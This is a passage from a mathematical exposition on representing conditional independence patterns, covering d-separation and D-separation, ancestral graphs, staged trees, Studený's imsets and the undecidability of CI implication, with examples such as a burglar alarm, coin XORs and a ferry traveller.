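2. The arrows cannot run in a circle, so at least one corner has both of its arrows pointing in. Call it plant 3.
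3. Plants 2 and 4 must be d-separated given plants 1 and 3. But conditioning on plant 3 opens the path 2 → 3 ← 4.

The burglar alarm example shows the opposite limitation. In an undirected graph, adding nodes to a separating set can never reconnect the two sides. A graph with no path between burglary and earthquake therefore also implies that they are independent given the alarm, which is false. The only undirected I-map has an edge between every pair of the three variables, so it does not represent the independence of the two causes.

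Many patterns, including the three copies of a coin toss, fit neither kind of graph. Pearl and colleagues report a result by Verma that no scheme can represent every probabilistic pattern with storage that grows only polynomially in the number of variables. Geiger showed that a collection of DAGs can represent any pattern, but the number of DAGs needed is exponential on average.

### When some variables are hidden

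An agent does not observe everything that affects what it sees. Suppose two neighbouring houses have alarms, a burglary in either house can set off its own alarm, and an unobserved power surge can set off both. The full DAG is

burglary 1 → alarm 1 ← surge → alarm 2 ← burglary 2.

Without the surge, no DAG on the other four variables is a perfect map. A perfect map would have to join each burglary to its own alarm and the two alarms to each other. Burglary 1 is independent of alarm 2, so alarm 1 must be a collider, with the arrow between the alarms pointing to it. But burglary 2 is independent of alarm 1, so the same arrow must also point to alarm 2. A DAG can avoid this contradiction only by adding an arrow, for instance from burglary 1 to alarm 2, and the agent's model would then no longer represent the independence between a burglary in one house and the alarm in the other.

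DAG patterns are thus not closed under dropping variables. *Self-Adhesivity in Lattices of Abstract Conditional Independence Models* (Boege, Bolt and Studený, 2024) notes that the patterns of discrete distributions are closed, since the remaining variables still have a joint distribution. Thomas Richardson and Peter Spirtes developed ancestral graphs to solve this problem, using a two-headed arrow to represent one or more hidden common causes. For the two houses, burglary 1 → alarm 1 ↔ alarm 2 ← burglary 2 is a perfect map. The test for independence in these graphs is m-separation, which works like d-separation but also counts the arrowheads on two-headed arrows, so each alarm is a collider.

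*Towards standard imsets for maximal ancestral graphs* (Hu and Evans, 2022) defines a maximal ancestral graph as one in which the directed arrows form no cycle, no two-headed arrow joins a node to one of its own ancestors, and every unjoined pair of nodes can be separated by some set of other nodes. Any DAG with hidden common causes has a graph of this kind on its visible variables, with the same independences and ancestor relations among them. However, the maximum likelihood estimate for such a model generally has no closed formula, and a numerical search for it may stop at a local optimum.

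Ancestral graphs also miss constraints that are not conditional independences. Take the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ with a hidden variable H that affects X₂ and X₄. The only CI statement among the visible variables is X₁ ⊥ X₃ | X₂. But the hidden structure also implies that the sum over x₂ of

P(x₂ | x₁) P(x₄ | x₁,x₂,x₃)

does not depend on x₁. To derive this, write the second factor as a sum over h of P(h | x₁,x₂) P(x₄ | x₃,h). Summing over x₂ turns the weights into P(h | x₁), which equals P(h) because H is independent of X₁. Now suppose that X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent fair coins and X₄ is a copy of X₁. The CI statement holds, so this distribution fits the ancestral graph, but the sum depends on x₁. No choice of H could have produced it.

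### A vector and its mean

Hidden variables call for a new kind of arrow. Derived variables cause a more basic difficulty, which Garrabrant and colleagues demonstrate with a vector X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), its mean Y, and Z = Y + N, where N is independent noise. X could be the energies of the particles in a gas, Y a temperature calculated from them and Z a thermometer reading. They prove that no DAG is a perfect map of X, Y and Z:

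1. X ⊥ Z | Y. Given the mean, only the noise affects Z, and the noise is independent of X.
2. Y ⊥ Z | X. The vector settles the mean, so nothing is left for Z to reveal about it.
3. Z is not independent of (X,Y), because Z is a noisy reading of Y.
4. In a perfect map, Y would d-separate X from Z, and X would d-separate Y from Z. d-separation satisfies Intersection, so Z would be d-separated from X and Y together with nothing conditioned on.
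5. By the definition of a perfect map, Z would then be independent of (X,Y), which contradicts step 3.

For example, let X be two fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the reading be their mean plus noise of +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability. The mean is 0, 1/2 or 1. If the reading is −1/4, both coins must have come up 0, and if it is 1/4, the probability that both did is 1/3. The reading therefore gives information about the coins, but not to someone who has already seen them.

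A perfect map cannot join Z to Y, because X separates them, or Z to X, because Y separates them, so Z has no edges. Giving each component of the vector its own node does not help, since each component is independent of Z given the mean and the other components. Ancestral graphs also fail. Replacing every two-headed arrow with a hidden common cause gives a DAG with the same separations among the visible nodes, so m-separation also satisfies Intersection.

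The graph X → Y → Z is still an I-map, and it can represent the distribution exactly because the table for Y can consist of zeros and ones. An agent that calculates with those tables will get correct results. But the graph does not show that the thermometer adds no information once all the energies are known, so the agent has to work this out from the table entries.

### D-separation with a capital D

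Geiger, Verma and Pearl had already proposed a way to handle functional relationships in the late 1980s. Their method marks each node that is a function of its parents as deterministic, and also treats a path as blocked if the conditioning set determines any node on it. Verma and Pearl describe an early version called ID-separation, and Pearl and colleagues call it D-separation, with a capital D. They report that it is sound and complete for DAGs with such nodes. In the alarm model, it yields the missing statement C ⊥ A | (B,E).

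By Pearl and colleagues' definition, D-separation covers the case of the vector and its mean, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that it "does not cover this case". If the graph X → Y → Z marks Y as a function of X, conditioning on X determines Y and blocks the path from Y to Z, so Y ⊥ Z | X. The test also yields X ⊥ Z | Y, and it does not make Z independent of the pair.

*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes a procedure that gives the same answer. For each deterministic node that is not conditioned on, the procedure replaces the arrows leaving the node with arrows from its parents. When conditioning on X, the chain becomes Y ← X → Z, where X separates Y from Z. The proof that no DAG is a perfect map under ordinary d-separation still stands, but this example does not show that D-separation is inadequate.

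D-separation can miss independences that follow from a deterministic relation. Let X₁ and X₂ be the values of two coins, Y their mean, and W a noisy reading of X₂ alone. The graph is X₁ → Y ← X₂ → W, with Y marked as deterministic. Since X₂ = 2Y − X₁, the mean and the first coin together determine the second, so X₂ ⊥ W | X₁,Y. D-separation misses this independence because the graph shows only that the coins determine the mean. Adding an arrow from Y to X₂ to show the reverse relation would create a cycle.

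This is consistent with the completeness theorem, which covers only what follows from the functions as the graph represents them. If Y were the larger of the two coins instead of their mean, the graph and its markings would be the same. But when X₁ and Y are both 1, X₂ could be either value, and W would be informative about it. The graph does not show whether a function can be solved for one of its inputs. A separate list could record such facts, but then the graph alone would no longer represent the pattern.

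D-separation also applies only to variables that already have a node. An agent that starts to think about the difference between the coins has to add a node for it and specify what determines it. Emmy does not know in advance which summaries will be useful, so she has to revise the graph each time she forms a new concept.

### Independences that hold only for some values

A statement such as X ⊥ Y | Z requires X and Y to be independent for every value of Z, and a graph cannot represent independence that holds for only some values. Agents often meet such cases because an action can determine which questions arise later. Suppose a traveller can drive or take a ferry. Storms do not affect the road, but they may stop the ferry from running.

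| Action | Weather | Ferry sails? | Probability of arriving late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | calm (0.7) | – | 0.2 |
| Drive | storm (0.3) | – | 0.2 |
| Ferry | calm (0.7) | yes (0.9) | 0.1 |
| Ferry | calm (0.7) | no (0.1) | 1 |
| Ferry | storm (0.3) | yes (0.5) | 0.1 |
| Ferry | storm (0.3) | no (0.5) | 1 |

If she drives, her lateness is independent of the weather. If she takes the ferry, she is late with probability 0.19 in calm weather and 0.55 in a storm. When she drives, whether her ferry sails is undefined.

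A DAG needs the sailing variable to have a value in every world, so we have to add a third value, "no ferry trip". Action and weather then point to sailing, and sailing points to lateness. This graph correctly implies that lateness is independent of action and weather given sailing. But it doesn't imply that lateness is independent of weather for drivers, because the path from weather through sailing to lateness is open given the action. It also doesn't imply that action and weather are independent given sailing, which is true because the action can be deduced from the value of sailing. D-separation does not help here, because the action is a function of its child, sailing.

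An event tree represents this situation as a branching sequence of events. Each path from the root to a leaf is a possible world, and the probabilities of the branches at each node sum to one. The driving branch contains no node for sailing. A staged tree adds colours to the nodes. Two nodes have the same colour, which means they belong to the same stage, if their branches have the same labels and probabilities. Calm and stormy drives share a stage because the chance of being late is 0.2 in both. The weather nodes share another stage because the forecast is the same whether she drives or sails.

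Jim Smith and Paul Anderson introduced chain event graphs in 2008 as a more compact form. A chain event graph merges two nodes if everything that can follow them is the same, including the colours, and merges all the leaves into one. The traveller's tree has nine branching nodes and ten leaves. Merging the two drives, and likewise the two sailings that go ahead, leaves seven nodes and a single end point. Since both kinds of weather lead a driver to the same node, the graph shows directly that lateness is independent of the weather for drivers.

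Trees are also well suited to representing choices. If a traveller can drive or take a ferry, the ferry branch specifies what would follow from taking the ferry, even if the traveller is certain to drive. The probabilities of the two options can be left blank. The tables of a Bayesian network can also specify what would follow from an action of probability zero. Neither structure provides a way to obtain the outcome probabilities for an action the agent never takes.

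The main drawback of staged trees is their size. One can unfold any DAG on a finite set of variables into a staged tree, where nodes for the same variable share a stage if its parents have the same values, but twenty binary variables give 1,048,575 branching nodes before any merging. The tree also orders the events along each path, even where the order is arbitrary, as with the traveller's choice and the weather. Any function of the path can serve as a derived variable, but the stages may not show when two such functions are independent.

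### When graphs are enough

One could object that these examples use badly chosen variables, and that an agent should pick variables at one level of detail, none of them a function of the others, and then assume faithfulness. Garrabrant and colleagues partly agree, describing causal graphs as powerful when the relevant variables are known and belong to the same level of abstraction.

A mathematical argument also supports faithfulness. Each CI statement is a set of polynomial equations in the entries of the DAG's probability tables. If the graph does not imply the statement, then by completeness some choice of entries violates at least one equation. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. So if the entries were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the result would be faithful with probability one. The fair coins in the XOR example are one of these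 probability-zero exceptions.

The argument depends on how the table entries arise. A derived variable's table contains only zeros and ones, which a smooth distribution would almost never produce. Deliberate control is another exception, even without derived variables. Let X be how far the outdoor temperature is above normal, and suppose a heating system responds with H = −X + M, where M is random error. The indoor temperature is Z = X + H + N, where N is other noise, so Z = M + N. If X, M and N are independent, Z is independent of X, although X affects Z both directly and through the heating.

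This is the only CI statement among the three variables, and the DAG X → H ← Z is a perfect map of it. An agent that assumed faithfulness would choose that graph and conclude that the heating has no effect on the indoor temperature. It might then switch the heating off in winter. A better-chosen response to outdoor temperature makes the independence more misleading.

Faithfulness is therefore most reasonable when the quantities are measured separately, nobody has tuned their effects to cancel out, and there is enough data to tell a weak dependence from none. In Solus's example, 11 kinds of molecule are measured separately in single cells, but cells regulate themselves, so some effects may cancel out. Faithfulness is a poor assumption for a model that includes both a gas and its temperature, or the effects of the agent's own efforts to keep something constant.

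An agent can also use a DAG only as an I-map, without assuming faithfulness. This is often enough for storing and updating beliefs if the agent already has a suitable graph. It helps much less with finding one, because methods that infer arrows from independences usually need some form of faithfulness to rule out other graphs.

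## Imsets: independence patterns as integer vectors

*On Probabilistic Conditional Independence Structures* (Studený, 2005) describes how a program that learns a graph from data can introduce false independences even when every statistical test it runs is right. The program joins every pair of variables, then deletes an edge whenever a test finds an independence. The smaller graph can imply further independences that nobody tested. For example, with two fair coins and their XOR, every pair of variables is independent, so the program deletes all three edges. The empty graph then implies that the XOR is independent of the two coins together, although the coins determine it.

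Milan Studený, a mathematician at the Czech Academy of Sciences, traces such errors to the limited range of patterns that graphs can represent. He wants every object in a notation for independence patterns to match some distribution, and every distribution's pattern to match some object. DAGs meet only the first condition. Studený's own notation, the imset, meets the second for all discrete distributions but not the first.

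### Elementary imsets and contraction

An imset (short for "integer-valued multiset") assigns an integer to every subset of the variables, including the empty set. With three variables, an imset is a list of eight integers.

Let a and b be single variables and K a set of other variables, and write abK for the set that contains a, b and everything in K. The elementary imset of the statement a ⊥ b | K, written u(a,b|K), is

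- +1 on abK and on K
- −1 on aK and on bK
- 0 on every other subset.

These are the four sets in the product formula P(a,b,k) P(k) = P(a,k) P(b,k). As Hu and Evans point out, taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum that equals zero, and the imset lists the coefficients of that sum. The same construction gives an imset u(A,B|C) when A and B contain several variables.

Adding imsets reproduces the semigraphoid rules. For example, by contraction, X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z | Y together imply X ⊥ (Y,Z). In the table, the first two rows add up to the third.

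| | ∅ | X | Y | Z | XY | XZ | YZ | XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(X,Y) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u(X,Z\|Y) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| u(X,(Y,Z)) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The entries for Y and XY cancel. Swapping Y and Z leaves the total unchanged, so for any background set W

u(X,Y|W) + u(X,Z|Y,W) = u(X,(Y,Z)|W) = u(X,Z|W) + u(X,Y|Z,W).

The first equation, read from left to right, is contraction. The second splits the joint statement into the parts that follow from it by decomposition and weak union.

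### Reading independences off an imset

Studený calls an imset combinatorial if it is a sum of elementary imsets, with repeats allowed. An imset is structural if some positive whole-number multiple of it is combinatorial. A structural imset u represents the statement A ⊥ B | C if, for some whole number k, the difference k·u − u(A,B|C) is still structural, where u(A,B|C) is the statement's imset.

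For example, let u be the sum in the table. Subtracting u(X,Z) from u leaves u(X,Y|Z), which is elementary, so u represents X ⊥ Z as well as the two statements whose imsets we added.

Intersection does not slip in the same way. Recall the vector X, its mean Y and a noisy reading Z of the mean, for which X ⊥ Z | Y and Y ⊥ Z | X hold and nothing else does. No DAG is a perfect map of this pattern. The imset u(X,Z|Y) + u(Y,Z|X) is one:

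1. Its entry on the empty set is 0. No elementary imset has a negative entry there, so no structural imset does either. Subtracting u(X,Y), u(X,Z) or u(Y,Z) would leave −1, so u represents none of the three unconditional statements.
2. The only other candidate is X ⊥ Y | Z. Its imset has +1 on Z, where u has 0, so subtracting it would leave −1 on Z. The only elementary imsets with −1 on Z are u(X,Z) and u(Y,Z). Both have +1 on the empty set, where the difference has 0, so neither can be part of the sum.

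An imset can therefore represent a detailed variable and its summary together, which was the first requirement on Emmy's model. For larger examples, we can run the test as a linear program that looks for non-negative multiples of the elementary imsets that add up to k·u − u(A,B|C). The program has one equation for each subset of the variables, so twenty variables give about a million equations, with about 50 million unknowns.

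### Entropy and supermodular functions

Entropy connects these vectors to probability. Let H(A) be the entropy of the variables in A taken together, with H(∅) = 0. The multiinformation of A is the sum of the entropies of its members minus their joint entropy:

m(A) = Σ H(i) − H(A), summing over the variables i in A.

It is zero when the variables in A are all independent and grows with the dependence among them. Now multiply each entry of an imset u by the multiinformation of the same subset, add up the results and write the total as ⟨m,u⟩. For an elementary imset, the entropies of single variables cancel and leave

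⟨m, u(a,b|K)⟩ = H(aK) + H(bK) − H(abK) − H(K),

which is the conditional mutual information of a and b given K. This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a ⊥ b | K holds.

Suppose that ⟨m,u⟩ = 0 for some distribution and a structural imset u that represents A ⊥ B | C. Then, for some positive integer k, k·u is the sum of u(A,B|C) and another structural imset. Their inner products with m are both non-negative and add up to zero, so each is zero and A ⊥ B | C holds. An agent that has checked the single equation ⟨m,u⟩ = 0 can therefore rely on every independence statement that u represents.

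The same argument yields rules that the semigraphoid axioms lack. Expanding both sides confirms that

u(a,b|c) + u(a,c|d) + u(a,d|b) = u(a,b|d) + u(a,c|b) + u(a,d|c).

The three conditional mutual informations on the left therefore have the same total as the three on the right. If the left-hand statements hold, so do the right-hand ones. But Boege and colleagues observe that the three left-hand statements already form a semigraphoid by themselves, so the right-hand statements can't be derived from them using the four axioms alone.

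None of this depends on logarithms. It needs only a function f on subsets for which ⟨f,u⟩ is non-negative for every elementary imset u. Such a function is supermodular, and an equivalent condition is that

f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) ≥ f(A) + f(B)

for all sets A and B. Multiinformation is supermodular. Entropy satisfies the reverse inequality, so it is submodular. It also starts at zero and never falls when a set gains a variable, and a submodular function with these two properties is a polymatroid. Polymatroids and supermodular functions give the same independence patterns, so choosing between them is a matter of convention.

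The pattern of a supermodular function f consists of the statements whose imsets have a total of zero. The sum u of those statements' elementary imsets is a structural imset with the same pattern. It represents each of the statements, since subtracting one statement's imset leaves the sum of the others. It represents no other statements, because ⟨f,u⟩ = 0 and, as before, this means every statement that u represents has a total of zero. Conversely, every structural imset shares its pattern with some supermodular function. Geometrically, the elementary imsets span a cone, the supermodular functions give the inequalities that bound it, and each face of the cone corresponds to one pattern.

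### The exclusive or of two fair coins

For two fair coins X and Y and their XOR, Z, each variable has one bit of entropy. Any two together have two bits, and so do all three, because any two determine the third.

| Subset | Entropy (bits) | Multiinformation (bits) | u(X,Y) + u(X,Z) + u(Y,Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| X | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −2 |
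| XY | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | +1 |
| XZ | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | +1 |
| YZ | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | +1 |
| XYZ | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |

The multiinformation m is zero except on XYZ, where u is zero, so ⟨m,u⟩ = 0. The imset u represents X ⊥ Y, X ⊥ Z and Y ⊥ Z because it is the sum of their imsets. Every other statement about the three variables, such as X ⊥ Y | Z or X ⊥ (Y,Z), has an imset with +1 on XYZ. Subtracting that imset from any multiple of u would leave −1 on XYZ, and no structural imset has a negative entry on the full set. So u represents exactly the three pairwise independences.

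If X equals 1 with probability 0.51 instead, Y ⊥ Z fails slightly and ⟨m,u⟩ rises to about 0.0003 bits. So the total also measures how far a distribution departs from a pattern, which makes it useful with real data.

Reading the last column of the table from bottom to top gives 0 on the empty set, +1 on each single variable, −2 on each pair and +3 on XYZ. This is the imset for three copies of one coin, the standard example of Intersection failing. The general operation replaces each elementary statement's conditioning set with its complement among the remaining variables. Boege and colleagues show that this swap turns every structural pattern into a structural pattern and exchanges Intersection with Composition.

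### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Every independence pattern of a discrete distribution comes from a structural imset, because the construction above turns the distribution's multiinformation function into a structural imset with the same pattern. Studený proves the theorem for all distributions with finite multiinformation, which include normal distributions with no exact linear relations among the variables.

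The theorem requires finite multiinformation, which can fail when one variable is derived from others. If the energies of gas particles are real numbers and the temperature is an exact function of them, the mutual information between the energies and the temperature is infinite, because the energies determine the temperature to any number of decimal places. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that an imset matches the independence pattern, although the imset for the vector of energies and its mean still happens to match. Rounding every quantity to finitely many values makes the theorem apply again.

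The converse of the theorem is false. Toss two fair coins C and D, let A be 1 if both land heads, and let B be 1 if at least one does. The coins are independent. A ⊥ B | C also holds, because tails on C settles A and heads on C settles B. The same goes for D, and the two coins together settle both A and B. The elementary statements that hold are

C ⊥ D, A ⊥ B | C, A ⊥ B | D and A ⊥ B | C,D.

Swapping each conditioning set with its complement gives

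C ⊥ D | A,B, A ⊥ B | D, A ⊥ B | C and A ⊥ B.

This second pattern is structural. Boege and colleagues give a supermodular function for it:

- 12 on ABCD
- 7 on ACD and BCD
- 6 on ABC and ABD
- 3 on every pair except AB
- 0 on everything else.

The total for A ⊥ B | C,D is 12 + 3 − 7 − 7 = 1, so the second pattern excludes that statement. But every discrete distribution that satisfies the pattern's four statements also satisfies A ⊥ B | C,D, so no discrete distribution has exactly this pattern. An agent that stored the imset would believe nothing false about a distribution that satisfies the four statements, but it would miss A ⊥ B | C,D.

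### Counting patterns on four variables

This gap does not arise with three variables, where all 22 semigraphoids are structural and are patterns of discrete distributions. With four variables, the classes differ. *Three Counterexamples on Semigraphoids* (Hemmecke, Morton and colleagues) reports how many semigraphoids there are and how many are structural, and Boege and colleagues give the same figures. *Algebraic Study of Discrete Imsetal Models* (Alkeswani, 2026) obtains the number of structural semigraphoids by listing the faces of the cone of elementary imsets.

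| Patterns on four variables | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Semigraphoids | 26,424 | Boege and colleagues |
| Structural semigraphoids | 22,108 | Hemmecke and colleagues |
| Discrete distributions | 18,300 | Studený, as of 2005 |
| DAGs | 185 | direct count, below |
| Undirected graphs | 64 | direct count, below |

A short calculation gives the last two rows. Four nodes form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 undirected graphs, and no two imply the same independences. A DAG's independence pattern depends only on which pairs are joined and which colliders have unjoined parents. DAGs with zero to six edges have 1, 6, 27, 60, 66, 24 and 1 distinct patterns respectively, for a total of 185.

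A DAG matches every undirected pattern on four nodes except the three that come from arranging the nodes in a square. Together, the two kinds of graph capture 188 patterns, about 1% of those that discrete distributions can have. Structural imsets capture every pattern that a discrete distribution can have, along with a few thousand that none has. The 1% figure doesn't measure how often each pattern occurs in practice.

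### Three conjectures that failed

Small cases had suggested that imsets might be simpler than they are. Hemmecke and colleagues answered three open questions about them, all in the negative.

Studený asked whether every structural imset is combinatorial, which would make the multiple in the definition unnecessary. They all are for up to four variables. For five, Hemmecke and colleagues found a structural imset that is not a sum of elementary imsets, although its double is a sum of sixteen. It can be built only by adding half of each of those sixteen, so a program that tried only whole-number combinations would wrongly reject it as non-structural.

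Studený's other question was whether the largest semigraphoids, apart from the one in which every statement holds, are all structural. With four variables they are. With five, Hemmecke and colleagues found one that is not. It contains 44 of the 80 elementary statements, and adding any one of the other 36 forces the rest to hold. If a supermodular function had this pattern, it would give each of those 36 statements a positive total. The contraction identities require the 36 totals to be equal, and some also require two of them to add up to a third. Positive numbers cannot satisfy both requirements, so no such function exists, and by the coverage theorem no discrete distribution has the pattern.

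The third question came from Alexander Postnikov, Victor Reiner and Lauren Williams, who were studying polytopes. One can divide space into regions according to the order of a point's coordinates, and a semigraphoid determines which neighbouring regions to merge. The semigraphoid is structural exactly when the merged regions come from a convex polytope, with one region for each corner, made up of the directions in which that corner lies farthest out. Postnikov and his co-authors asked whether a polytope always exists when every region has as few walls as possible. Hemmecke and colleagues answered with a semigraphoid on four variables:

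2 ⊥ 3 | 1,4, 1 ⊥ 4 | 2,3, 1 ⊥ 2 and 3 ⊥ 4.

The imsets of these statements have the same sum as those of 2 ⊥ 3, 1 ⊥ 4, 3 ⊥ 4 | 1,2 and 1 ⊥ 2 | 3,4. So any distribution that satisfies the first four statements must also satisfy the second four, but the semigraphoid does not contain them.

### Standard imsets and learning graphs

For DAGs, imsets are much better behaved. The standard imset of a DAG with node set V is

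u = δ(V) − δ(∅) + Σ [δ(parents of i) − δ(i and its parents)],

where the sum runs over all nodes i, and δ(A) stands for the imset with 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. In the burglar alarm model with the neighbour's call, B and E point to A, and A points to C. The formula gives +1 on ABCE, A, BE and ∅, and −1 on ABE, AC, B and E. This equals u(B,E) + u(C,(B,E)|A), the two independences that define the model.

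Hu and Evans list the properties that make this imset useful. It has at most 2n nonzero entries for n variables. A distribution satisfies the DAG's independences exactly when the imset's total for that distribution is zero. Two DAGs have the same standard imset exactly when they imply the same independences. For instance, rain → wet → slippery, the reversed chain and the fork all have the imset u(rain, slippery | wet).

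The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for DAGs, is also linear in the standard imset u, apart from a constant. The BIC is the best log-likelihood a DAG can achieve minus a penalty proportional to its number of parameters. Given N samples, let H and m be the entropy and multiinformation of the observed frequencies. The best log-likelihood, in bits, is −N times the sum of the conditional entropies of the nodes given their parents. That sum equals H(V) + ⟨m,u⟩, so the DAG's log-likelihood is N⟨m,u⟩ bits lower than that of a model that assumes no independences. For the penalty, let r(A) be the number of combinations of values that the variables in A can take. The DAG then has r(V) − 1 − ⟨r,u⟩ parameters, which for the alarm model is 16 − 1 − 7 = 8.

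A change of coordinates makes the vectors simpler still. The characteristic imset is

c(A) = 1 − Σ u(B), summing over all sets B that contain A.

For sets of two or more variables, c(A) is 1 if some member of A has all the other members as parents, and 0 otherwise. In the graph B → A ← E, c is 1 on AB, AE and ABE, and 0 on BE. The entries for pairs show which nodes are joined by an edge, and the entries for triples show which colliders have unjoined parents. Coons, Hollering and Paul (2026), in *Polyhedral Geometry of Degree-Bounded Characteristic Imset Polytopes*, note that the entries for pairs and triples determine all the others.

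Finding the best DAG now means maximising a linear function over the polytope whose corners are the characteristic imsets. Linear programming works well on such problems, but it requires the polytope's inequalities, which are generally unknown, and the dimension grows exponentially with the number of variables. Coons and colleagues reduce the dimension by limiting the number of parents each node can have. For twenty variables with at most two parents each, it falls from 1,048,555 to 1,330. They find all the inequalities when each node has at most one parent. When two parents are allowed, they find several large families of inequalities, which are complete for four nodes, but the number and complexity of the inequalities still grow quickly. The burglar alarm needs two parents, so the fully solved one-parent case is too narrow for a model in which either of two causes could explain the same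 event.

Hidden variables weaken the method again. Hu and Evans extend the standard imset to ancestral graphs, which allow for hidden variables. Five-node ancestral graphs have 285 distinct independence patterns, counting relabelled copies once, and the imset represents 284 of them exactly. The exception is a ring of five two-headed arrows. Among the 13,303 patterns on six nodes, the imset misses some independences in 54 cases, and in one, a ring of six, it is not structural.

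### What an imset leaves out

An imset does not encode which variable is the cause and which is the effect, as the rain example shows, and it contains no other information about time. An agent that uses an imset as its world model can therefore infer a causal or temporal order only by combining the independence pattern with some further assumption.

It also contains no account of mechanism. The alarm that rings for either cause and the one that needs both share the imset u(B,E). A DAG at least comes with probability tables, which differ between the two. The imset of a DAG can be turned into the same factorization by moving the terms with negative entries to the other side of the product formula. For the XOR pattern, however, the formula becomes

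P(x,y) P(x,z) P(y,z) = [P(x) P(y) P(z)]²,

which does not mention the joint probability P(x,y,z) at all. An agent could check that its beliefs satisfy the equation, but could not use it to work out that Z is the XOR of the coins.

Imsets also leave out the number of values each variable can take, which can affect which independences are possible. Alkeswani studies this by turning each statement back into polynomial equations in the probabilities and splitting their solutions into irreducible parts. For three binary variables, the solutions for X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Y | Z split into two parts, one where X is independent of (Y,Z) and one where Y is independent of (X,Z). This is because, when Z has only two values, X ⊥ Y | Z makes the dependence between X and Y a product of two factors, one for how X varies with Z and one for how Y does. X ⊥ Y then requires one of the factors to be zero. But if Z has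 four values and records the results of two coin flips, X and Y, both original statements hold and neither alternative does. The imset is the same in both settings, so an agent has to do this reasoning outside the imset. Doing it with algebra can be hard, since Alkeswani's software could not finish the calculation for three variables with three values each.

Imsets alone do not show whether one variable is an exact function of another. For example, an exact copy Y of X and a noisy copy both have the zero imset. To record the difference, one can add a vector with +1 on XY and −1 on X. Weighting each entry by the entropy of its set and summing gives H(XY) − H(X), which is zero exactly when X determines Y. Boege and colleagues mention such an extension of structural patterns, which František Matúš and Studený had studied earlier, but do not pursue it.

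Size is harder to deal with. Each new variable doubles the length of the vector, so twenty variables need 1,048,576 entries. An agent can store only the nonzero entries, which works well for DAGs because they have so few, but patterns that no DAG matches aren't guaranteed to have few. The number of inequalities that decide whether a vector is structural grows even faster. There are 5 for three variables and 37 for four, and Boege and colleagues report 117,978 for five.

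The doubling is especially a problem for Emmy, who cannot fix her variables in advance. An imset covering all 4,140 variables that three binary facts allow would have 2⁴¹⁴⁰ entries, a number with 1,247 digits.

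## Why no finite set of rules and no algorithm is complete

An agent that stores some CI statements needs to know which others follow from them. The implication problem is to decide whether a CI statement holds in every discrete distribution that satisfies a given list of CI statements. The semigraphoid axioms settle some cases, and imsets settle more. In 1988 Pearl conjectured that the axioms were enough to derive every valid implication. Studený found a valid rule that they miss in 1989, and in 1992 he proved that no finite list of rules is complete. In 2022 Cheuk Ting Li and, independently, Lukas Kühne and Geva Yashfe proved that no algorithm can decide every case.

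### Rules that need more and more premises

The imset identity in the previous section proved a rule that the axioms miss. Studený states it as follows:

a ⊥ b | c, a ⊥ c | d and a ⊥ d | b together imply a ⊥ c | b.

A more direct proof compares how much information b, c and d each carry about a. If a ⊥ b | c, then b and c together carry no more information about a than c does alone, so b carries no more than c. Likewise, if a ⊥ c | d and a ⊥ d | b, then c carries no more than d, and d no more than b. All three therefore carry the same amount. So b and c together also carry no more than b does alone, which means a ⊥ c | b.

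The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Take variables b₁, …, bₙ and the n premises

a ⊥ b₁ | b₂, a ⊥ b₂ | b₃, …, a ⊥ bₙ | b₁.

Following the premises around the cycle shows that every bᵢ carries the same information about a, so each premise also holds with its two b variables swapped. For instance, a ⊥ b₂ | b₁ holds.

This conclusion needs all n premises. Suppose we drop the last one, a ⊥ bₙ | b₁. Then no elementary statement follows except the n − 1 premises that remain, because each of the others fails in some distribution that satisfies them:

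- For a statement about two of the b's, let a be constant and let the b's depend on one another.
- For a ⊥ bⱼ, let all the variables be copies of one fair coin.
- For a ⊥ bⱼ | bₖ with k < j, let bⱼ, …, bₙ be copies of a fair coin a, and let the other b's be constant.
- For a ⊥ bⱼ | bₖ with k > j + 1, let bⱼ and bₖ be fair coins, let a be their XOR, and let the rest be constant.
- For a ⊥ bⱼ given two or more of the b's, toss fair coins for all the variables in the statement, but allow only outcomes with an even number of heads. Any three of these coins are independent. Let the rest be constant.

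By symmetry, the same is true whichever premise we drop. So a valid rule with fewer than n premises, applied to the n statements of the cycle, can only return statements already on the list. Any finite set of rules has a rule with the most premises, and the set cannot derive the conclusion of a cycle with more premises than that rule.

### From halting programs to independence

Studený's theorem does not exclude an algorithm, because a program could still generate the cycle rule for every n. Abo Khamis, Kolaitis and colleagues proved in *Decision Problems in Information Theory* (2020) that a program can detect every implication that fails. It looks for a counterexample in which every variable has at most two values, then at most three, and so on. An algorithm can settle each case because it is a question about polynomial equations in finitely many probabilities. If the implication holds,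 the search runs forever, and an agent running it can't tell whether a counterexample is still to come.

Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, proved that nothing can supply the other half. The proof is the end of a chain of reductions, each showing that a solution to a later problem would solve an earlier one:

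1. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program ever stops. No algorithm can decide this for all programs.
2. A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. The word problem for finite monoids asks whether some equations between products, such as xy = z, force another equation to hold in every finite monoid. Yuri Gurevich proved in 1966 that this is undecidable too.
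3. Every finite monoid has a copy among the maps g from some finite abelian group to itself that satisfy g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t). Multiplication becomes doing one map after another.
4. CI statements can force random variables to behave like such a group and its maps.

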